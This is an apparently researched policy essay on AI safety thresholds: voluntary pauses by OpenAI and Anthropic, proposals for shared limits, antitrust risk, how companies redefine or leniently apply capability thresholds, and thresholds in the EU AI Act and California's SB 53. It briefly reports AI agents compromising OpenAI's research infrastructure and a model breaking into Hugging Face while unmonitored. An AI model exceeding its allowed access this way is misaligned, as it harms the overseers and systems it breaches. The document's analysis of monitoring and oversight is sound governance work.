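Both companies slowed down later in the year. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely to slow down, even while its promise to do so was in place.

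OpenAI was the first to pause. On 20 July, it shut down a service used for training after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its newest models for two weeks. The pause began before the finding about Astra, so it was prompted by an incident rather than a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped all use of its most advanced models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. The company later said it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this had hurt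 its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

The Next Web interprets OpenAI's data as showing that the computing power was moved to other work rather than left idle. If so, OpenAI lost less than two weeks of research to the pause, although the riskiest work was still delayed.

Anthropic's pauses at the end of November are a better test, because no threshold in its policy required them. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if necessary. Lotz reports that Amodei said no security incident had led to the decision, and that he considers six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its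 misuse filters improve. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after this. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend. Still, the rise should make people more sceptical of a developer that says its shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

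These pauses show that a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to, but not that rules are unnecessary. Both companies chose pauses they could withstand and decided when to end them. Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. This inconsistency is a good reason to want a rule.

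The clearest sign that competition still matters is Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, Anthropic will accept only about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it thinks everyone should accept. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of models once AI starts to improve itself, and a 14-day wait for each would add up to only 84 days.

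### Proposals for shared thresholds

If every developer faced the same threshold, none would need a competitor clause. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that he wanted voluntary slowdowns to become more common until the industry had shared requirements, backed by outside auditors, governments or international organisations. Both companies have since proposed possible requirements.

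Amodei's plan, as Parekh summarises it, is a law with five principles for companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Companies would have to observe the waiting period before using a new model to help build the next. Capability thresholds would stop them from training or releasing models without matching gains in safety and security.

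Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could add stricter rules in most areas but could not weaken the federal ones. This rule is asymmetric, like those in the previous section, although Congress could still lower the floor. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness, even if they complied with the law. That would give developers a reason to be careful if a statutory threshold turned out to be too lax.

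OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI would start with a check on how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the first threshold should be or what evidence developers would need to pass it.

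These limits are meant to loosen. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they "can increase over time" as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the proposal, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is close to right if each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. If someone independent decides, the criticism is too harsh, because a limit that rises only with proven safety is a reasonable way to allow corrections.

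Tying the limit to human abilities is riskier. People can do more with AI than without it, so if regulators measured human ability with the latest AI tools included, each new model would raise the limit for the next one, even if safety had not improved. A comparison with the tools of a fixed year, like the one in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, would avoid this.

Companies that share a limit also need to measure it the same way. Pachocki has suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. People often express this as perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely next words or word fragments. A loss of 1.9 gives about 6.7. Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and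 other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's own figures, which companies rarely share. He welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore keep making its models more capable at the same loss. As reinforcement learning improved, a limit based on loss alone would allow increasingly dangerous models without anyone amending it.

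Any shared threshold also has to cover the small, careless newcomer in the earlier example. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic proposed a law that would apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder. These limits spare start-ups a heavy burden. But a small firm that trained a dangerous model cheaply would fall outside the law, and its larger rivals could cite it under their competitor clauses. A law that exempts small firms should therefore bar larger ones from using an exempt firm to invoke those clauses.

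Foreign developers raise a similar problem. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so under an American threshold, companies will always have a foreign rival to cite when they invoke a competitor clause. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for international standards with common measurements and incident reports. The part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that Amodei describes makes a narrower proposal, to embed evaluators across the industry. That would not set a common threshold, but it would help with verification, and companies that could trust reports about each other's safeguards would have less reason to assume those safeguards were weak.

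### The antitrust problem

Developers could try to agree on a threshold without waiting for legislators, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several leading companies agreed to delay their best models, customers could argue that this was an agreement to limit supply.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

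Companies that agree on AI safeguards cannot rely on good intentions as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might well treat a shared technical standard for AI safeguards more leniently than a ban on price competition, but a company's lawyers cannot promise that it will.

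Competition law is much less restrictive when companies act separately. Pachocki proposes that each developer adopt the limits individually, and a company that publishes its own threshold and keeps to it whatever others do has not made an agreement with them. A competitor clause could weaken this defence, because an offer to hold back as long as others do resembles an invitation to collude, even though it is a sensible response to a collective-action problem.

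American law generally protects competitors who lobby together for a regulation, even one that would limit competition between them. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore campaign together for a statutory threshold with much less legal risk than if they agreed on the same threshold in private.

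## Deciding that a threshold has been reached

Even a threshold shared by every developer has no effect until someone formally finds that a model has reached it. This finding, called a determination, applies the rule without changing its text. A developer can therefore get much the same result by applying a threshold leniently as by loosening it, but with no board vote, notice period or change log entry.

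Whoever applies a threshold has to decide what its words mean, how to measure the model and how much evidence is enough. Suppose a framework requires safeguards for any model that can do the work of a junior researcher. A strict evaluator takes this to mean most of the work, gives the model a week on each task, and declares the threshold crossed if it probably has been. A lenient evaluator takes it to mean all of the work, allows an hour per task, and waits until nobody could reasonably doubt the result. Both apply the same wording, but the lenient evaluator could keep clearing models for a year after the strict one had stopped.

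### Changing a constitution without amending it

The constitutional scholar Richard Albert distinguishes codified changes to a constitution, which appear in its text, from uncodified ones, which alter its meaning in practice but not its words. Judges make many uncodified changes when they interpret a clause, and governments and legislatures make them too. A clause can also lose its force because nobody uses it. Canada's constitution still lets the federal government annul a provincial law within a year, but no government has done so since 1943, and provinces can in practice ignore the clause.

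Many scholars suspect that when a text is hard to amend, people change how they interpret it instead. For example, after the US Supreme Court had struck down two federal laws against child labour, Congress proposed an amendment in 1924 to allow such laws. Only 28 states ratified it, eight too few, but in 1941 the court upheld a federal ban anyway, under the same constitutional text. In Japan, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament and approval in a referendum, and none has ever passed. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe suggested making the amendment rule easier in 2013 and met resistance. In 2014 his cabinet reinterpreted the clause that renounces war, so that Japan could help to defend its allies.

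Other countries fit less well with the hypothesis that judicial interpretation is mainly a substitute for amendment. India amends its constitution often, yet its Supreme Court has also found rights to privacy, education and a clean environment in a clause that mentions only life and personal liberty. Germany also amends its constitution often and has a powerful constitutional court. If the hypothesis were right, judges in these countries would have less reason to be inventive. Donald Lutz inferred in 1994 that a long-lived constitution with few amendments must be changing by other means. This assumes that the change has to happen somewhere, and nobody has a reliable count of uncodified changes to check it against.

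A hard amendment rule probably gives people a reason to reinterpret a text, but an easy one does not stop them from doing so. Companies have more opportunity to reinterpret their rules than governments do, because the executives who want a change often interpret the policy themselves, without a court. One advantage of Anthropic's easy amendment rule is that when the company wanted to settle what a threshold meant in 2026, it changed the text, where readers could see it. If every amendment had needed someone else's consent, the company might have been more tempted to reinterpret the old wording in an internal memo.

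### Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Over two years, Anthropic has several times amended and applied its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could bring every other dangerous capability sooner than people can prepare for it. The table shows how the threshold's definition has changed, based mostly on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

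| Date | What would reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower level: a model that can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling |
| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, but explicitly of progress in AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
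| July 2026 | Models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at up to five times the cost, or a doubled pace of progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to accelerate further |

The March 2025 split has a good innocent explanation, which is that replacing a junior researcher and speeding up a whole field are different events that call for different safeguards. Separate levels also let a company attach lighter duties to the level its models will reach first. But Anthropic gained little immediately from the split, because no released model was then close to either level.

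On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Reaching that level would have required the company to write an affirmative case about the risks. It did part of this anyway by publishing a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 the same day, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic's official answer stayed "no" for as long as there was any doubt. Nine months earlier, the company had treated similar doubt about weapons as a reason to activate stricter safeguards.

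In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone.

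On 24 February, two weeks after calling the lower level hard to rule out, Anthropic removed it. The finding about Opus 4.6 did not cause the change, because the company cannot have rewritten its whole policy in a fortnight. A level that nobody can apply with confidence does need repair, but Anthropic could have kept it and written a better test. After the removal, a model that replaced junior researchers would no longer cross any research threshold unless it also doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic now concedes that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter consequences may be sensible, and the lower level could have become one of them.

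The April change looks like a real clarification. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the more natural reading, doubling overall progress, which is also much harder to meet. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much harder. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so doubling overall progress through software alone means improving algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Anthropic wrote on its website that the April edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this definition in the policy's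 change log.

The July change is harder to defend. Suppose AI capabilities used to grow by 10 points a year and would now grow by only 5 without AI's help. If AI keeps the pace at 10, it has doubled what people would have managed alone, but Anthropic made clear that this does not meet the threshold. Its reason is that the threshold should catch runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may stay steady. That is a fair point about speed, but a company in this position would owe half its progress to AI, and its staff might already struggle to check the AI's work.

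The baseline had also changed by July. The February wording required double the pace of 2018–2024. The July wording requires double the fastest pace that Anthropic has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year until 2024 and then at 14 for reasons unrelated to AI. The February wording would require 20 points a year, and the July wording could require 28. This could happen, because Zinner notes that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up.

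The next Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the July text took effect. Nothing shows that the company chose the wording with that assessment in mind, and it openly said the threshold had been hard to define. But a company that redefines a threshold so soon before measuring itself against it cannot expect outsiders to assume good faith.

In the public version of that report, published in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 "plausible". METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of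 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's defence is that 1.97 is less than 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. This supports the finding but not the way Anthropic presented it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That wording would also have made it clear to readers that a measurement error of 2% could change the answer.

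The stock-market filings that Zinner compares show Anthropic's position changing within about two weeks. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened to it and said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based partly on forecasts, and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

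The policy allows Anthropic to rely on forecasts, which is sensible if measurements arrive late. A suspicious reader would point to what happened before Anthropic's November finding. METR published its findings on 5 November, and the next day Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, said that the threshold looked already crossed. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because Anthropic had them redacted from METR's work. On balance the November finding was cautious, since Anthropic could have waited for a model that clearly qualified, but outsiders had already made a denial difficult.

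The November finding also leaves it unclear when an outside review is required. Anthropic must obtain one for a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company's pace has crossed the threshold but no particular model has, Anthropic could argue that it does not yet need the review. It has not made this argument, and adding one sentence to the policy would settle the question.

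### Astra and a framework under revision

OpenAI handled its doubts about Astra more cautiously. In August 2026 it restricted work on the model while it was still unsure, and 25 days later it concluded that the model was Critical. OpenAI then described a model that, given the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's definition is slightly harder to satisfy because it requires the model to work without human help. Kovacs (2026) uses the stricter wording in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*. If OpenAI read its definition loosely, that made it more likely to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

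A suspicious reader could point to the timing of the rewrite, which OpenAI announced after the first warning but before the finding. A company could declare one model Critical while preparing a definition that the next model would not meet. OpenAI also made the finding only when it considered its safeguards ready, so the finding delayed the release by just two days.

The August announcement gives little evidence that OpenAI was redefining the threshold to suit itself. Constantin reports that OpenAI said most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. The most concrete changes were to monitoring. OpenAI now requires classifiers that sample every token (the small units of text a model reads and writes) and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This applies to reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI had not monitored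 the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, which shows that a safeguard that starts only after a capability finding fails if the finding comes too late.

OpenAI did not announce a new definition of Critical in August, and its September post still referred readers to the 2025 framework. It therefore judged Astra by the definition in force when the question arose, as a fair procedure would require. A revised definition should be tested by applying it to Astra's test results. If Astra would no longer be Critical, OpenAI has loosened the threshold and should give readers evidence that the old one was too strict.

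### Who should measure

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, including its findings on thresholds, and also propose changes to the thresholds. If a finding would be inconvenient, they can revisit either the measurement or the rule. Having someone with no part in amendments decide whether a threshold has been reached would prevent them from revisiting the measurement.

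METR comes closest to filling that role, and the terms of its reviews have improved. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether they mattered. The redactions did matter, because they covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a legitimate reason, but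 the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement rather than check it.

Independent measurement would probably not have reversed Anthropic's findings in 2026. METR agreed with the February report's finding that the risk was very low, and most of its relevant researchers leaned towards Anthropic's conclusion about July. But the reasoning would have changed, because METR would not have counted a missing answer as a no or described 1.97 simply as less than 2. Outsiders can also be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. A company should therefore be able to appeal against an evaluator's finding, but to its trustees rather than its own executives. Both sides' reasons should be published, and the safeguards should be in place during the appeal.

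### What to do with an unclear result

Treating an unclear result as a crossing would have made more difference. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the pace has at least doubled.

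In the earlier example, wrongly loosening a threshold did ten times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, so a board had to act once the chance of danger passed about 9%. A 40% chance is far above that. The chance of a full crossing was lower, because the policy's definition has further conditions and a different baseline. But METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which makes the automation condition easy to meet. Under this rule, Anthropic would probably have declared a crossing in August, almost three months before it did.

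Counting doubt as a crossing also gives a developer a reason to measure well, because vague tests make it more likely that a crossing will be declared. If a crossing had to be proved, vague tests would help the developer, since they would never prove one. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a crossing occurs when the upper end of the estimate's interval reaches it. With errors as wide as METR's, an estimate of about 1.4 would count as a crossing, so a developer that wanted to reach a higher estimate without crossing would have to narrow the interval.

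The drawback is false alarms. Tests of the most capable models are often ambiguous, and a rule that halted development at every ambiguous result would halt it most of the time, so developers would soon abandon it. A rule works better if doubt immediately triggers the less disruptive consequences, such as outside review, tighter security and limits on internal use, and the more disruptive ones follow if the doubt remains after a fixed period. OpenAI did something close to this with Astra.

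### Fixing the test in advance

Anthropic's first policy named its tests in advance. The company dropped this practice in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had stopped registering gains by August 2026 because its models had reached the top of the scale. A list of tests fixed in 2023 would have been useless by then, which supports the company's explanation.

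Leaving the method undecided until the results are in lets the developer choose the answer, even unintentionally. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on which reasonable analysis is used, and it falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who wanted to stay below 2 could do so honestly by choosing one defensible method over another.

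Medical researchers had the same problem. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments funded by the US government. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other practices changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

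A developer could do the same for each model. Before testing a model, it would file its method with the outside evaluator, including the benchmarks, the baseline period, which models count and how it will treat missing data. After that, it could improve the method only for later models. This rule would have let Anthropic replace tests that were no longer useful, while requiring it to set its baseline before it saw the July figures.

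### No loosening near a threshold

Fixing the test does not help if the developer can still change the threshold. A further rule would forbid loosening any threshold that a current or forthcoming model may be about to reach, but would still allow tightening it. If the threshold's wording was ambiguous, the stricter reading would apply until the ban ended.

This rule would have constrained Anthropic twice. The company said on 10 February that it could barely rule out the lower research level, so it could not have removed that level on 24 February, although the rest of the new policy could have taken effect. In July, with its own estimates near 2, it could not have applied a narrower definition to the August report. It is less certain whether the rule would have applied to the April clarification, because that depends on whether the productivity reading was ever a serious one. The rule would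 not have affected OpenAI's decision on Astra, which OpenAI judged by the old text.

The weakness is that somebody has to say when a threshold is near. If the developer's own admission triggers the bar on amendments, the developer will stop making admissions, and rules should encourage candour like Anthropic's statement of 10 February. A better trigger is an outside estimate, for example that the company's next model has at least a 10% chance of crossing the threshold.

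The bar could also keep a bad threshold in force for a long time. Anthropic was arguably near some version of its research threshold from February to November, and a mistaken definition would have stayed in force for all nine months. A developer should therefore be able either to correct the definition for models whose training has not begun, through the full amendment procedure, or to accept that it has crossed the threshold, apply the safeguards, and then argue for a change. The second option is realistic only if the company can bear the consequence. If it faced a pause of several years, it would be more likely to withdraw the policy than to wait for the bar to end.

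## Thresholds written into law

A company can withdraw its own safety policy, but it has to obey a statute until legislators change it. Legislators work slowly, and a computing threshold can be out of date within a few years. One solution is for the legislature to set a threshold and delegate to an agency the power to adjust it within limits.

A statute can limit the direction in which an agency may move a threshold, the evidence it needs and the procedure it must follow. For example, the statute might set a threshold at 10^26 operations and let the agency move it anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26. The agency could lower the threshold within months if smaller models became dangerous, but a developer that wanted it above 10^26 would have to persuade the legislature.

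### Who gets lobbied

Delegation moves much of the lobbying from the legislature to the agency. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often end up with regulation that serves them, because a few firms care intensely about each decision and most of the public barely notices it. An agency that computes thresholds would be easy to influence because it would deal with the same dozen developers all year and rely on them for figures about their own models.

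Legislators get more public attention than an agency does, but they have their own reasons to help developers, such as jobs, campaign money or the hope that a national company will succeed. It is hard to say in general whether legislators or an agency would resist pressure better, and the limits on the agency probably matter more than which of them decides. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators can use procedures to steer an agency, because if it must consult people and publish evidence, opponents learn of a change before it is final.

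These limits bind only the agency. The legislature can still rewrite the threshold, the conditions for changing it, or the whole statute. In the United States, Congress can also override state laws.

### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", including testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

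Because the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, a mistake in setting it does less damage. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk.

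The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art", for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the wording does not settle whether to raise or lower the threshold. Algorithms have been improving at the same time as hardware has become cheaper. The first trend is a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, but the second is a reason to raise it, because more and more ordinary models cross it.

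*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the presumption. Under the earlier test, raising the threshold to ease the burden on firms is erosion, because that reason would disappear if compliance were free. Raising it on evidence that it no longer picks out the dangerous models would be a correction. The same new number could result from either, and Article 51 does not require the Commission to show whether a change is erosion or a correction.

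LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the criteria for systemic risk were among the items the Commission put aside. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. It was still 10^25 at the end of July. Inaction prevented a loosening that two large governments wanted, but it would also have prevented a tightening.

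### The list of high-risk uses

The AI Act also has thresholds that depend on use. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, that have to meet stricter requirements. Under *Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission may add a use if it falls within one of the listed areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. The Commission may remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection.

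The criteria for judging risk come close to the test of whether a change would make sense if compliance were free. They include how autonomously a system acts, how many people it could harm, whether those people can avoid it and whether the harm is reversible. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits to individuals and society. The list does not include the provider's compliance costs. A provider could present these costs as a loss to society, but would then have to explain who would lose which benefits.

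Article 7 of the EU AI Act is less asymmetric than it looks, because the Commission cannot add a use outside the areas listed in 2024 without new legislation, however strong the evidence.

### Approval by silence

The Commission uses the same procedure to change the computing threshold and the list of uses. *Article 97* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires it to consult experts from every member state first. The change then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend this period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power at any time.

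Three months is much longer than the notice Anthropic or OpenAI promises. But a change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, and the EU treaties make it hard for them to object. In Parliament, an objection needs a majority of all members, present or not, which is 361 out of 720. A vote of 360 to 294 in favor of blocking a looser threshold would therefore fail. In the Council, an objection needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

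The same procedure applies to loosening and tightening. A more protective version would let a stricter threshold take effect if neither institution objects, but require both to vote for a looser one.

Parliament would also struggle to reverse a change it regretted. After the three months, it can revoke the Commission's power, but the looser threshold stays in force. Restoring the old one would take new legislation, which normally only the Commission can propose. Anthropic's board has a similar problem, because only two executives may propose changes to its policy.

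### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's largest loosening of the AI Act so far was made through an ordinary law rather than these procedures. The Commission proposed that law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated it from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before 2 August, when the main high-risk rules were due to apply. It entered into force on 27 July.

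The table shows its main changes, taken from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The last column is a judgement, as in the earlier table of Anthropic's changes.

| Subject | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 | Looser |
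| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 | Looser |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it | Looser |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Required from 2 August 2026 | Required from 2 December 2026 | Looser |
| Sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban on AI systems that make them | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Tighter |
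| Systems that the EU's AI Office supervises | Those whose provider also made the underlying model | Also those from the same corporate group, and those in very large online platforms | Probably tighter |

The Omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold or the conditions in Article 7. But it postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7, so artificialintelligenceact.eu gives December 2027 as the earliest date the article applies. If that is right, the Omnibus delayed the Commission's power to add high-risk uses as well as the rules for existing ones.

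The sixteen-month postponement can also exempt some products for many years. The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before their start date only if its design later changes significantly. Under the old date, a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. Now it is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new copies. Many products will lose the exemption because software changes often, and systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

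Legislators gave a reasonable explanation for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules, so starting on time would have raised costs and caused confusion. This explanation fails the cost-free test, so readers should ask for the full calculation. The recitals, which give the reasons for the law, mention the costs to companies but do not estimate the harm from sixteen more months without the rules. As with Anthropic's testing interval in 2024, people moved a deadline after missing it.

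The Commission originally proposed that the rules apply once it found the standards ready, and no later than the dates in the table. That would have tied the length of the delay to its cause, the unfinished standards. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and finishing the standards late can't postpone the rules further unless legislators amend the law again.

Some critics think the Omnibus loosened too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time. White & Case agrees that the extra time does not materially reduce companies' work. On this view, the delay postpones protection without lowering the standard. That is mostly right, except for the products that become permanently exempt.

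The Omnibus combined the delay with a popular ban on "nudifier" apps, so in the final vote, a member of Parliament who wanted the ban but opposed the delay could not vote for one without the other. Splitting the package into the parts that loosened rules and the parts that tightened them, as suggested earlier for AI companies, would have avoided this.

The Omnibus gives the Commission a new power to relax some requirements for products that other EU laws already cover, but only if those laws protect people at least as well and overall protection does not fall. Parliament and the Council, which set these limits, could postpone the same requirements for every product without meeting any such condition.

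### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, leaves most decisions about thresholds to developers. The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

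Developers must explain in the framework how they define their capability thresholds and how they revisit and update the framework. The law does not set how strict the thresholds must be. In effect, California requires every large developer to write an amendment rule but does not require an independent approver, a particular majority or any advance notice.

If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material", so a developer could treat each of several small changes as immaterial. Comparing the new text with the last version the developer justified would prevent this.

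Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the computing threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. An analysis for a State Assembly committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

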